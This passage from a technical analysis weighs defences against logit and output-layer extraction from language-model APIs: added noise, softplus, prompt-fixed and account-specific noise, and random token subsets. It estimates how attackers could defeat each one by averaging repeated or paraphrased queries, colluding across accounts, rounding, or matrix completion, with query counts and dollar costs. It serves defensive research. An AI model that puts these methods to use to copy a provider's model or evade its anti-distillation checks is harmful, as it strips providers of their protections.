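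| Setting | MMLU (%) | Perplexity | KL divergence | Top-50 agreement | Successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.78 | 3.40 | 0 | 1.00 | singular values |
| +1 on 25% of tokens | 54.61 | 3.73 | 0.09 | 0.81 | none |
| +2 on 10% | 49.52 | 4.47 | 0.23 | 0.71 | none |
| +2 on 50% | 49.28 | 4.49 | 0.38 | 0.66 | none |
| +3 on 10% | 44.75 | 6.43 | 0.59 | 0.51 | none |
| Gaussian, σ = 1, on 25% | 55.28 | 3.58 | 0.12 | 0.85 | none |
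| Gaussian, σ = 1, on 50% | 53.65 | 3.74 | 0.22 | 0.76 | none |
| Softplus only | 57.78 | 3.26 | 3.22 | 1.00 | inversion |
| Softplus, +1 on 25% | 56.67 | 3.35 | 3.25 | 0.92 | adapted inversion |
| Softplus, −1 on 25% | 56.87 | 3.39 | 3.26 | 0.93 | adapted inversion |
| Softplus, Gaussian, σ = 1, on 25% | 56.55 | 3.37 | 3.27 | 0.94 | none |

Without softplus, every setting that stopped the attacks lowered MMLU scores by at least 2.5 points. Boyle and colleagues describe adding 2 to half the tokens as conservative because a well-known watermark makes the same change with little harm to text quality, but in their own test it lowered the MMLU score by 8.5 points. The harm may be greater for smaller models. Gaussian noise on half the tokens raised perplexity from 19.34 to 39.85 on GPT-2, but by only 10% on Mistral-7B.

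Softplus with Gaussian noise lowered the MMLU score by only 1.2 points. The factor α, which averages 2.5, widens the gaps between high-scoring tokens, so the noise changes their order less often.

The probabilities are badly distorted, however, with a KL divergence above 3. Nearly all of that comes from the softplus step, which produces a divergence of 3.22 before any noise is added. After this step, a token's probability is proportional to 1 + exp(αz). In the toy example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, setting α = 2 raises the probability of Paris from 0.67 to 0.84.

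The 1 in that expression can also have the opposite effect. Suppose the top logit is 10 and α = 1. The top token then has a weight of about 22,000, but the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary have a weight of at least 1 each, so its probability cannot exceed about 41%. With α = 4, the same token would have a weight of more than 10¹⁷, far above the other tokens' combined minimum of about 32,000. The random draw of α, which the user never sees, can therefore change how confident the model appears.

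The MMLU and perplexity tests would mostly miss this. A multiple-choice answer depends on which option scores highest, and Boyle and colleagues generated the text for the perplexity test at a temperature of 0.1, where the model nearly always picks its top token. Someone who samples at a temperature of 1, or who reads the logprobs, could notice a much bigger change.

### Why the toy model and Mistral-7B give different results

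Mistral-7B is much larger than Khilar's toy model, but its size alone doesn't explain why noise hid its width. Suppose each of the V logits has a variance of 1, and the total variance is spread evenly over all h directions. Each direction then has variance V/h, and with noise of σ = 1 the threshold from random matrix theory is h²/V prompts. For Mistral-7B that is only 524, fewer than the 4,097 prompts the attack needs without noise. For the toy model it is below 64 for any vocabulary larger than 64 tokens. With equally strong directions, noise of this size would hardly slow the attacker in either model.

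The likelier explanation is that real models use some directions much more than others, as the power-law decay reported in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* suggests. Noise can then hide the thousands of weak directions while leaving the strong ones visible.

The Mistral-7B results are consistent with this. The bend at position 4,096 was visible under noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 but not 0.5. If the bend disappears at the threshold, the weakest directions have a variance between about 0.11 and 0.45. If logits with variance 1 were spread evenly across the 4,096 directions, each direction would have a variance of 7.8.

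Khilar's paper doesn't state the toy model's vocabulary size or the number of prompts, so repeating this calculation for that model would require getting both from the published code. Still, a toy model with equally strong directions is an easy target, so its result isn't good evidence that an attack would work on a real model.

### Were these the strongest attacks?

The biggest gap in the Mistral-7B tests is the number of prompts. In theory, the number an attacker needs grows with the fourth power of the noise's standard deviation. At a standard deviation of 0.25, 10,000 prompts were enough to show a bend, so about 2.6 million should be enough at a standard deviation of 1. But 10,000 weren't enough at 0.5, so the attacker should need more than 160,000 at a standard deviation of 1. Both figures are rough.

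At four logits per query, that is 1.3 billion to 20 billion queries. The 2024 attack on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct cost $5 per million queries, and at that price the total would be roughly $6,000 to $100,000. This is much more than the original attack cost, but a determined competitor could afford it if an API still allowed such queries.

In one test, Boyle and colleagues collected up to 50 sets of 10,000 responses, averaged the sets, and looked for the width in the average. The noise added 2 to half the tokens, which gives a standard deviation of 1. When each repeat of a prompt received fresh noise, the defence failed after about 40 repeats. This makes sense because averaging 40 answers cuts the standard deviation to about 0.16, which is between the noise level at which a drop was visible and the one at which a bend was visible. When the noise was fixed for each prompt, they used new prompts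 for every set, and the defence held for all 50 sets.

The second result is weak evidence about the defence, because averaging the responses to 50 different prompts shrinks the useful variation between prompts as much as it shrinks the noise, so the attacker gains nothing. The 500,000 responses would have been far more useful as separate columns of one large matrix. An attacker wouldn't need to store them all, because the 32,000-by-32,000 covariance matrix takes about 4 gigabytes and can be updated one response at a time. By the estimate above, 500,000 prompts might have been enough to reveal the width. Boyle and colleagues leave open whether the prompt-fixed defence can be broken.

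The rule for reading the singular values was also weak. Boyle and colleagues describe it as the largest difference between neighbouring values, whereas Carlini and colleagues used the largest ratio. Either rule can miss a bend in the values. If the differences are between raw values, Boyle and colleagues' rule also favours the top of the list, where the values are largest.

Ellis and colleagues built a detector for eigenvalue curves with no clear drop. It compresses the large eigenvalues, brackets the region where the signal fades into the noise, and picks the point of sharpest curvature. For OLMo-3 7B, whose true width is 4,096, the bracket ran from 3,585 to 4,730, and the final estimate was only a few positions off. That noise came from rounding, so an attacker would have to retune the detector for deliberate noise. The detector also needs enough data, and on Llama-3.1-8B the bracket fell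 well below the true width.

Another statistical approach, parallel analysis, compares the data with scrambled copies of itself. *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (2020) describes a version for noise that is stronger in some places than in others. It flips the sign of each entry at random, which destroys the low-rank pattern but keeps the size of every entry, then counts the singular values that exceed those of the flipped copies. According to *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026), however, existing versions of parallel analysis can overlook weak signals when others are very strong. Language models probably have that mix of signals, so parallel analysis might undercount h too.

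Noise that takes only two values may also be removable by rounding. Once an attacker has a fair estimate of the output space, they can subtract the part of each response that lies inside it. In Mistral-7B that space covers only 13% of the dimensions, so most of the noise remains. The attacker can then round each remaining value to the nearer of the two possible noise values and subtract the result from the original response. Repeating this a few times might recover almost exact logits. This wouldn't work against Gaussian noise, which can take any value.

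Softplus with Gaussian noise is the hardest of these defences to judge, because neither the threshold formula nor simple rounding applies to it. Since softplus hardly changes large positive logits, an attacker might keep only those entries, treat the rest as missing, and fit a low-rank matrix to them. Boyle and colleagues report no such test and call for more work on attacks against defences that apply softplus and then add noise. No other group appears to have published a replication or an attack, so all the evidence for this defence comes from the team that designed it.

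## Can noise be averaged away by repeating queries or using many accounts?

About 40 repeats of each prompt defeated the fresh-noise version of Boyle and colleagues' defence, because independent errors cancel when an attacker averages them. Suppose a token's true logit is z, and M answers to the same prompt show z + e(1), z + e(2) and so on, where each error has mean zero and variance σ². The variances of independent errors add up to Mσ², and dividing the sum by M divides its variance by M². The average answer is therefore z plus an error with variance

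Mσ² / M² = σ² / M

Averaging M answers reduces the standard deviation of the noise to σ/√M. In the Paris example, noise with σ = 1 puts Lyon ahead of Paris in about 24% of single answers. Averaging 16 answers reduces the standard deviation to 0.25, and Lyon is then ahead only about 0.2% of the time.

APIs return logprobs, which differ from the logits by an offset that is the same for every token but changes whenever the noise changes. The offset cancels in the difference between two tokens' logprobs, so the attacker averages that difference, and the average has variance 2σ²/M. Averaging probabilities would leave a bias because softmax is nonlinear. Top-K lists can introduce another bias, since a token near the cut-off appears mainly when the noise has raised it. An attacker with access to logit bias can avoid this by forcing the token into every list.

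### Can a cleverer estimator do better than the average?

Caliber is a defence that adds Gaussian noise to the logits of APIs that return scores. Its designers, Wang and colleagues, prove a minimax bound for the repeated-query attack. For every possible estimator, they take the logit vector on which it performs worst, then ask how small that worst error can be. They measure noise relative to S, the median gap between the model's top two logits, and write v = σ²/S². After M queries with fresh noise, the worst-case squared error per logit, divided by S², is at least v/M. The plain average achieves exactly this. To bring the error down to a level v_use, the attacker therefore needs

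M ≥ v / v_use

If a model has S = 2 and the noise has σ = 2, then v = 1. An attacker who wants a remaining error of 0.5, a quarter of the gap, has v_use = 0.25² = 0.0625 and needs 16 queries. If the provider doubles σ, the attacker needs 64 queries.

In the proof, the true logits are drawn from a normal distribution with variance ρ². The best possible estimator then has an average squared error of ρ²σ²/(Mρ² + σ²), which approaches σ²/M as ρ grows. An estimator's worst-case error is at least as large as its average error, so no estimator can have a worst-case error below σ²/M.

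By the same argument, an attacker who could already predict each logit to within about 0.5, perhaps from a related open model, would have ρ = 0.5. In the example with 16 queries, this halves the squared error from 0.25 to 0.125. Knowing the output layer helps more. The bound allows for any logit vector, but a language model's logits lie in an h-dimensional subspace. An attacker who knows that subspace can discard the noise outside it, which for Mistral-7B leaves 4,096/32,000, or 13%, of the variance. Sixteen repeats then reduce the noise as much as about 125 would without that knowledge.

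Wang and colleagues limit their claim to recovering the logits for one input. They leave open how many queries an attacker would need to train a surrogate or reconstruct the output layer, both of which combine answers to many inputs.

### When repeats are worth the money

*CREDIT* (2026), a method for proving that someone has copied a model, also relies on Gaussian noise. The paper reports a test in which the attacker had a fixed number of queries and could use them to repeat inputs. Sending every input m times left only 1/m as many distinct inputs, and the surrogate's accuracy collapsed as m grew. The paper concludes that averaging is economically impractical.

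That conclusion depends on fixing the total number of queries. Wang and colleagues kept the number of inputs the same and let the attacker make extra queries to repeat them. With 16 repeats per input, the surrogate was nearly as accurate as one trained on undefended outputs. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) argues that the cost of good new prompts and the cost of extra API calls grow very differently, whereas most studies give the attacker a single budget and one query per prompt. An attacker with plenty of money but few useful prompts would repeat those prompts.

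Repeating prompts can reduce the total number of queries needed to extract the output layer, even when the attacker can send unlimited new prompts. The threshold from random matrix theory was N > V(σ²/λ)², where λ is the variance of the logits along the weakest direction. Averaging M repeats replaces σ² with σ²/M, so the number of distinct prompts needed falls by a factor of M². The attacker sends each prompt M times, so the total number of queries falls by a factor of M.

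With V = 32,000 and σ² = 4λ, the attacker needs about 512,000 prompts if each is sent once. Sending each prompt ten times reduces this to 5,120 prompts, or 51,200 queries in total. Repeating stops helping near h distinct prompts, because the attacker needs at least that many to count h dimensions. The formula is least reliable near that limit, since it assumes few signal directions. Even so, fresh noise is a poor choice for protecting the output layer.

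### Prompt-fixed noise and near-duplicates

If the noise is fixed for each prompt, M identical queries return M identical answers, and their average still has variance σ². For this reason, *ADS-C* (2026), which describes a defence for classifiers, uses perturbations that depend only on the input. The drawback is that if the perturbation changes the answer to an input, that answer will be wrong every time, and neither an attacker nor an honest customer can correct it by asking again.

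The key that determines the noise should depend only on the prompt or the hidden state, which the logit bias doesn't affect. If it depends on the whole request, including its settings, an attacker can change the logit bias of an irrelevant token by 0.01 and get a new draw of noise for the same prompt.

An attacker can also get around report-only noise by repeating the prompt and counting the sampled tokens. For a token with probability p, the error in its estimated logprob after M samples is about √((1 − p)/(pM)). For Paris, with p = 0.67, 100 samples give an error of 0.07. For a token with p = 0.0001, getting the error down to 0.1 takes about a million samples, so counting mainly reveals the logprobs of likely tokens unless the attacker can use logit bias to raise the others. Prompt-fixed decoding noise prevents this attack.

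Small changes to the wording reopen the averaging attack. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker can collect M near-duplicates of an input, each with its own noise, provided the model gives them nearly the same logits. Paraphrases work in the same way. Suppose that the paraphrases' true logits scatter around the original's with variance δ² and an average shift of b. The squared error of the average is then

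b² + (σ² + δ²) / M

With σ = 1, δ = 0.3 and no shift, averaging over 16 paraphrases leaves an error of 0.26, only slightly more than the 0.25 from exact repeats. But a shift that all the paraphrases share does not average out. For example, adding a polite phrase to every version might make a formal next word more likely each time.

The shift doesn't matter to an attacker who wants the output layer, because averaging several logit vectors gives W times the average of their hidden states, which still lies in the model's output space. Averaging near-duplicates could therefore restore the benefit that prompt-fixed noise took away. The near-duplicates would have to share the variation that the attacker is looking for, because averaging shrinks any differences between them. Boyle and colleagues averaged unrelated prompts, so their test doesn't show how well averaging near-duplicates would work.

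A provider can remove extra spaces and ignore capital letters before computing the noise, but this doesn't catch paraphrases. It can also look for suspicious traffic. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) describes variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. The senders wanted training data for other models, and nothing in the report suggests that they were averaging scores, but an averaging attack with near-duplicate prompts would probably look similar.

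### When an API has only a few possible answers

Some APIs vary their answers without drawing new noise each time. OpenAI's did when Finlayson and colleagues measured gpt-3.5-turbo, and they modelled it as picking at random from n fixed outputs for each prompt. Combining scores from different outputs would corrupt the full logit vector. Instead of averaging, they sorted the answers:

1. The attacker sends the prompt without logit bias and notes the two most likely tokens.
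2. In each later call, the attacker biases k − 2 other tokens into the top-k list, leaving room for those two.
3. The gap between the logprobs of the two unbiased tokens identifies the output, because biasing other tokens doesn't change it.
4. The attacker groups the answers by this gap and repeats the calls until one group covers the whole vocabulary.

For a vocabulary of v tokens, this takes nv/(k − 2) calls on average. With 100,000 tokens, top-5 lists and four possible outputs, one full vector takes about 133,000 calls, compared with 25,000 for an API that always gives the same answer.

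A provider that chose between a small number n of stored noise patterns would be vulnerable to the same method. The attacker could reconstruct each noisy vector exactly and average them, which would reduce the variance to a minimum of σ²/n if the patterns were independent. Fresh Gaussian noise prevents the attacker from sorting responses by pattern, because the gap between the two tokens is different every time, but the attacker can keep reducing the variance by averaging more responses.

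### Noise that differs between accounts

A provider might give each customer different noise, either to stop customers from combining their answers or to find out who leaked them. The simplest version gives each account a secret list of offsets, one per token, and adds it to every answer. A fixed list of offsets adds at most one dimension to the answers and hides nothing. An attacker with several accounts can remove the offsets by subtracting each account's average answer before combining the data.

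A stronger version computes the noise from both the account and the prompt. A single account then learns nothing new by repeating a prompt exactly. But if m accounts send the same prompt, they receive m independent noise draws, and averaging them reduces the variance to σ²/m. The same minimax bound applies, with accounts in place of repeats.

Attackers can get many accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' traffic with requests from unrelated customers. These campaigns collected text and reasoning, so they are not evidence about attacks on noisy logprobs.

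The table shows how an attacker could have divided 16 million queries if the noise had σ = 1 and depended on both account and prompt.

| Accounts per prompt | Remaining standard deviation | Prompts covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16,000,000 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 160,000 |
| 24,000 | 0.006 | about 670 |

Using 16 accounts per prompt would remove most of the noise and still cover a million prompts, while using every account for every prompt would be wasteful. Banning accounts one at a time does little to prevent this. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) attributed another 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool, part of which also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

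Broader measures seem to work better. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, October 2026) estimates from early evidence that Anthropic's new methods reduce harvested data by around 90% to 99%. If an attacker averages scores over a fixed set of prompts, losing 90% of the answers makes the noise left after averaging about three times larger, and losing 99% makes it ten times larger.

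Some providers may prefer to add noise only for suspicious accounts. Wang and colleagues design Caliber for this, and in a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers. The approach spares most honest users, but it is weak against an attacker who controls many accounts. If one account escapes suspicion, it receives exact scores and the attacker doesn't have to average anything. The attacker can also send the same prompt from several accounts to find out which of them get altered answers. According to the agencies, the companies behind distillation campaigns already use quality checks to detect countermeasures.

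If the provider uses one secret key to generate noise for all accounts, colluding accounts can't average the noise away by sending the same prompt, because they all get the same noise. But the provider then can't tell from a leaked answer which account received it. With account-specific noise, it could subtract the true logits from the leaked scores and compare the remainder with the noise it gave each account.

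This tracing can survive a lot of averaging. If m accounts average their full logit vectors, each account's match with the remaining noise is about √(V/m) standard deviations above chance. With V = 32,000 and 100 accounts, that is still about 18 standard deviations. Tracing becomes much harder if the attackers release only a surrogate trained on the scores.

A provider could combine the two kinds of noise, for example by giving 90% of the variance to noise that every account shares and 10% to noise that differs between accounts. Colluding accounts could then remove at most the 10%, however many there are. When the provider investigates a leak, it can subtract the shared noise, so it can still trace the leak as long as rounding or noise added by the attacker doesn't obscure the account-specific part. Paraphrasing a query would still produce new draws of both kinds of noise.

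### Averaging over the whole model

Even without repeats or near-duplicates, a surrogate averages noise as it learns, because it has to fit many answers with one function. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) study this problem in a framework they call model privacy. The provider has a function f and answers each query x with f(x) plus a perturbation. The attacker sends n queries and fits a surrogate to the answers. The privacy level of a defence is the surrogate's expected error when the attacker uses the best strategy and f is the hardest function in its class. The utility loss is the average squared perturbation in honest users' answers. Wang, Yang and Ding compare defences with the same utility loss, since a provider could otherwise get a high privacy level by returning pure noise.

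Their main results concern smooth functions f of d numerical inputs. If f can't change faster than some fixed slope, the squared error after n queries shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/d) without a defence, and to (σ²/n)^(2/(2 + d)) with independent noise of variance σ². For one input, σ² = 1 and a target squared error of 0.01, the attacker needs 10 queries without noise and 1,000 with it, ignoring constant factors.

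For ten inputs the figures are 10¹⁰ and 10¹², so the multiple is again 100. In general, the multiple is σ² divided by the target error, which is also the number of repeats needed to average a single answer to the same accuracy. Wang, Yang and Ding conclude that independent noise offers little protection. This is fair for an attacker who wants a rough copy, since a target error of 0.1 means ten times as many queries, but less so for one who needs high accuracy. Fixing the noise for each prompt doesn't change the rate, because the queries in this analysis are all different.

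Correlated noise can slow the attacker much more than independent noise. In long-range correlated noise, the correlation between two perturbations k places apart falls slowly, in proportion to k^(−γ), with γ between 0 and 1. Neighbouring answers are wrong in the same direction, so averaging them removes little of the error. The correlation adds a term of σ²n^(−γ) to the attacker's error after n queries. With γ = 0.2 and σ² = 1, reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 100,000 queries, compared with about 32 for independent noise and one input.

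The result assumes that the attacker submits all the queries in one batch, drawn independently from the same distribution as honest users' queries. It also assumes that this distribution covers a bounded space without gaps. Because the queries arrive together, the provider can sort them and give similar inputs similar noise. An API that answers immediately can only correlate noise across queries in the order they arrive, and Wang, Yang and Ding note that the attacker may then learn faster. A provider could instead compute the noise as a smooth function of the hidden state, so that paraphrases received nearly the same noise. The function would have to be nonlinear, because a linear one would keep every answer in an h-dimensional space and still reveal the model's width.

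Noise is most correlated when the same constant is added to every answer. A surrogate learns the constant along with the function, so its error never falls below the utility loss. However, an attacker could find the constant from a few known correct answers, and the output-layer attack can subtract it even if its value is unknown.

Order Disguise goes further by exploiting the attacker's learning method. Here the attacker fits polynomials of one variable and uses a statistical criterion to choose their order (the highest power). The provider's function has a low order, and the provider adds a perturbation shaped like a higher-order polynomial. One component of the perturbation is large enough to make the attacker choose the higher order, and another makes the resulting copy predict badly. The provider scales the perturbation to the permitted utility loss. With n queries drawn from a Gaussian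 distribution, the ratio of the attacker's error to the utility loss grows at least as fast as (ln n)².

Wang, Yang and Ding tested this with the function (2x − 1)², between 20 and 500 queries, and a utility loss of 0.25. Without a defence, 20 queries were enough to recover the function, and independent noise barely helped. Of the five options they compared, only Order Disguise made the attacker's error larger than the utility loss. But an attacker who limited the polynomial's order to two would not be misled. The defence also requires the provider to know that the attacker is fitting polynomials and to see the whole batch of queries before answering.

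Their most realistic test used a hate-speech detector built on a language model. With no defence in place, the attacker obtained a copy with 85% accuracy after 1,000 queries, and randomly shuffling the class probabilities in some answers hardly hindered the attack. Misleading Shift, another defence, worked much better. It finds the most common class in the attacker's batch and raises that class's score in every answer, which led the copies to label almost everything the same way. The shift is again a constant offset, so an attacker with a small set of correctly labelled sentences could probably estimate and undo it.

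## What does showing a random selection of tokens achieve?

When an API shows a random subset of tokens, the scores it reports are exact, so the attacker has to fill in missing scores instead of averaging out errors. A provider could choose the tokens in several ways. With a uniform subset, the API draws K tokens at random from the whole vocabulary. With a pool subset, it draws K tokens at random from a longer list of likely ones, such as the top 50. With a noisy top-K list, it adds a random number to each token's logit, picks the K tokens with the highest totals, and reports their original logprobs.

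However the random tokens are chosen, their scores stay exact, so this defence doesn't protect secrets that a few scores can reveal. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues identified the number format of a model's logits from a single API call. They searched for a constant that, when added to every logprob, gives only numbers that the format can represent. They found that GPT-4 used 32-bit logits and GPT-4o used 16-bit logits. Twenty random tokens should work about as well as the top twenty, since the constant is the same for every token.

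Uniform subsets can also reveal more than the ordinary lists they replace. Without logit bias, a top-20 list never shows the other 31,980 tokens in a vocabulary of 32,000, however often a customer repeats the prompt. A uniform subset consists almost entirely of those unlikely tokens, and repeated queries eventually reveal all of them. An honest customer who wants the score of the model's most likely token sees it, on average, in only one response out of 1,600.

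Listing the tokens in order without their scores would not solve the problem. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) found that the order of the tokens is enough to recover a model's final layer approximately, unless the API shows only a few top tokens. Similarly, Boyle and colleagues arranged random numbers in the order of Mistral-7B's logits, and the singular values of those numbers alone revealed the model's hidden dimension. If an API listed a new uniformly random subset of 20 tokens in order each time, 160,000 repeats would show each token about 100 times, alongside about 1,900 random others, which is enough to place it within about one percentile of its true rank.

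### Gumbel noise turns the list into a sample

For noisy top-K lists, the type of noise determines how easily an attacker can interpret the selection. Gumbel noise has the formula −log(−log U), where U is a random number between 0 and 1. If a provider adds independent Gumbel noise to every logit, the token with the highest total is a random draw from the model's own probabilities. *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) proves that the tokens with the K highest totals, in order, are a sample of K tokens without replacement. This is equivalent to drawing one token according to the probabilities, removing it, rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and repeating until K tokens are drawn.

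In the toy example, the chance of drawing Paris and then Lyon is 0.67 × 0.24/0.33, or about 0.49. The table gives the results for K = 2.

| Token | Probability | Share of lists with the token first | Share of lists that include the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Lyon | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Rome | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

If the API lists the tokens in order of their noisy totals, an attacker can repeat the prompt and estimate the probabilities from how often each token comes first. If the order is hidden, the last column still depends on the probabilities but is not proportional to them. Kool and colleagues point out that when K equals the number of tokens, every token appears every time. For smaller K, the attacker can search for probabilities that would produce the observed frequencies.

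These frequencies matter most when a provider combines a noisy top-K list with noise on the reported scores, because an attacker could ignore the scores and count how often each token appears. Longer lists make rare tokens faster to count. Rome, for example, appears in 30% of the lists but would make up only 9% of single samples.

Multiplying the Gumbel noise by a factor β is equivalent to sampling at temperature β, which means dividing the logits by β before the softmax. A small β gives nearly the ordinary top-K list and a large β gives nearly a uniform subset, but in both cases an attacker can recover the logits from how often each token appears. Gaussian noise has no such simple formula relating frequencies to logits, but tokens with higher logits still appear more often, so an attacker who knows the noise level could simulate the selection and adjust the logits until the simulated frequencies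 match the observed ones.

### How quickly repeats fill the gaps

Suppose the API draws a new uniform subset for every query. After M repeats of one prompt, the expected number of tokens that have never appeared is

V(1 − K/V)^M

With a vocabulary of V = 32,000 tokens and K = 20 random tokens shown per query, the expected number of tokens the attacker hasn't seen falls to 1 after about 16,600 repeats of the query. Seeing every token takes about 17,500 repeats on average.

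An attacker needs only about 220 repeats to see 4,096 different tokens, because the early lists rarely overlap. Finlayson and colleagues showed in 2024 that if the attacker already knows the model's output space, about h scores determine all the others, so 220 repeats would be roughly enough for a model with h = 4,096. In practice, the attacker would want somewhat more to limit the effect of rounding errors.

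Finding the output space in the first place is harder. The simplest attack needs scores for the same set of at least 4,096 tokens across thousands of prompts, but after 220 repeats any two prompts have only about 524 tokens in common. Collecting complete vectors for 4,100 prompts would take about 68 million queries.

No published study appears to have tested any of these random lists as a defence on a language-model API. The closest work is an attack by Ellis and colleagues that used the logprob of one sampled token per query. By the Gumbel result, this is a noisy top-K list with K = 1. They sampled each of 20,000 prompts up to a million times and put the results in a table with one row per prompt and one column per token. They then repeatedly deleted the row or column with the most gaps until no gaps remained, and estimated the hidden dimension from the remaining table. With the largest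 budget, about 800 billion tokens per model, they recovered the exact value for 4 of 32 models and came within 10% for 12. The worst estimates were off by 49% to 64%, possibly because even a million samples per prompt were too few.

Much of their difficulty came from models concentrating probability on a few tokens. Even for a prompt that left the model unusually uncertain, the top 100 tokens held 68% of the probability, or 14% at temperature 2. To find such prompts, they searched through strings of five random characters from sets such as emoji, Arabic and Braille. With a uniform subset, an attacker could skip this search, because every token is equally likely to appear whatever the prompt.

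Ellis and colleagues also prove how many samples per prompt are enough when every token is equally likely to be shown. For 5,000 prompts and a 95% chance of at least 4,096 shared tokens, their formula gives about 250,000 single-token samples per prompt. Showing 20 tokens at a time reduces this to about 12,500 queries per prompt, or 63 million in total. At the earlier price of $5 per million queries, that costs only about $310, so fresh uniform subsets are a weak defence.

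Random subsets drawn from a pool of the most likely tokens hide more, because tokens outside the pool never appear. If the API shows 5 tokens from a pool of 50, an attacker needs roughly 45 repeated queries to see the whole pool, compared with one query for a top-50 list. If the API also accepts logit bias, the attacker can push 49 chosen tokens into the pool beside the most likely one. The 45 queries then reveal 49 new logits, or about 1.1 per query. The 2024 attack on top-5 lists reveals 4 per query, so the pool raises the number of queries needed by less than a factor of four.

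### When the subset is fixed for each prompt

As with prompt-fixed noise, a provider can use a secret key to show the same 20 tokens every time a prompt is repeated. The attacker's logit matrix is then missing 99.94% of its entries.

Matrix completion means recovering a matrix from some of its entries, which is possible when the matrix has low rank. In the toy model, Rome's logit always equals Paris's minus twice Lyon's. An attacker who has learned this rule and sees logits of 2 for Paris and 1 for Lyon can fill in 0 for Rome. To complete a matrix without knowing the rules, Candès and Recht (*Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, 2008) choose the matrix with the smallest sum of singular values among those that match the known entries. They prove that this recovers most n-by-n matrices of rank r from about n^1.2 · r · log n random entries, up to a constant factor. *The Power of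 Convex Relaxation* (2009) shows that any method needs on the order of n · r · log n entries for a random matrix.

These results are meant for ranks much smaller than n, and a language model's hidden dimension is too large for them to be useful. With n = 32,000 and r = 4,096, even the smaller formula gives about 1.4 billion entries, more than the 1.02 billion in the whole matrix.

Each logit that the API shows for a prompt gives the attacker one equation for the h numbers in the hidden state. With K = 20 and h = 4,096, the attacker has 20 equations for 4,096 unknowns, which isn't enough to determine the hidden state even if the attacker knows W. In the toy model, where h = 2, Lyon's logit could still have any value if the attacker sees only Paris's. *Deterministic Conditions for Subspace Identifiability from Incomplete Sampling* (2014) makes a similar point about the output space, that h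 or fewer scores can generally take any values, so they contain no information about which h-dimensional subspace they came from.

Only the scores beyond the first h constrain the subspace. *A Characterization of Deterministic Sampling Patterns for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2015) considers columns with exactly h + 1 known entries. Each such column adds one constraint, so narrowing the possible matrices to a finite number takes at least h(V − h) columns, or 114 million for these dimensions.

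The same count can be used to estimate how much an attacker could gain from completing the matrix when the subsets are fresh. Repeating a prompt 1,000 times reveals the scores of about 14,900 tokens. Determining the hidden state uses 4,096 of them, which leaves about 10,800 constraints. About 10,600 such prompts would supply the 114 million constraints, using about 11 million queries instead of 63 million. With 1,000 repeats per prompt, an attacker would need at least that many queries, and no known algorithm is guaranteed to succeed with so few at such a high rank.

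### Learning the output space from pairs of tokens

When every prompt shows fewer than h scores, exact completion is impossible. The attacker can still estimate the output space, because it depends on the covariances between tokens, and each covariance involves only two tokens.

Suppose the logits of Paris and Lyon vary independently across many prompts, each with a variance of 1. Since Rome's logit is Paris's minus twice Lyon's, its covariance is 1 with Paris and −2 with Lyon, and its variance is 5. An attacker who sees only two of the three tokens for each prompt can estimate these variances and covariances by averaging over the prompts that show each pair. The resulting 3-by-3 covariance matrix has rank 2, so the attacker learns the hidden dimension even though no response showed all three tokens.

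*One-sided Matrix Completion from Two Observations Per Row* (Cao, Liang and Valiant, 2023) proves that this works with just two random entries per row, where each row would be a prompt. The product of the two entries is a noisy estimate of how those two columns vary together, and the method uses the low rank to fill in the pairs of columns that never appear together. The number of rows needed grows as r² · d · log d, where r is the rank and d the number of columns. On genome data from 250 people, with ten observations for each of 1.5 million variants, the method came closer to the true structure than the alternatives, and ordinary matrix completion failed.

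Seeing one token's score per prompt is not enough to recover the output space. *Subspace Learning with Partial Information* (Gonen, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2014) shows this with two scores of equal size, whose signs always match in one case and always differ in the other. Each score on its own looks the same in both cases, so no number of single observations can distinguish them. An API that showed one uniformly chosen token per prompt, and always showed the same token for a given prompt, would therefore hide the output space much better than one that showed two.

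The attack works when more tokens are shown, but slowly. With a uniformly random subset of 20 tokens, any particular pair appears together about once in 2.7 million prompts. Gonen and colleagues prove that the number of examples must grow by a factor of (d/K)² when the learner sees only K random coordinates out of d, and that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For 20 tokens out of 32,000, the factor is 2.56 million. If each query draws a fresh subset, an attacker would do much better to repeat each prompt 16,600 times.

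All of these results require the choice of entries to be independent of their values, which is exactly true of uniform subsets. Ordinary top-K lists violate this requirement because two tokens appear together mainly when both have high scores, which biases the estimated covariances. This is another way in which replacing a top-K list with a uniform subset helps the attacker.

### How many prompts the pair method needs

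Treating the hidden logits as noise gives an estimate of the attack's cost. If the attacker replaces every hidden logit with 0 and multiplies every visible one by V/K = 1,600, the resulting estimates are correct on average. For logits with mean 0 and variance 1, the error in each estimate has a variance of about 1,600, so hiding all but 20 tokens works roughly like adding noise with a standard deviation of 40. Putting this noise level into the threshold from random matrix theory, N > V(σ²/λ)², gives the table below. Here λ is again the variance along a direction of the output space, and the cost assumes $5 per million queries.

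| Direction | λ | Prompts to detect it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of all variance | 3,200 | 8,000 | $0.04 |
| 1% of all variance | 320 | 800,000 | $4 |
| Equal share among 4,096 directions | 7.8 | 1.3 billion | $6,700 |
| Weakest in Mistral-7B, high estimate | 0.45 | 400 billion | $2 million |
| Weakest in Mistral-7B, low estimate | 0.11 | 6.8 trillion | $34 million |

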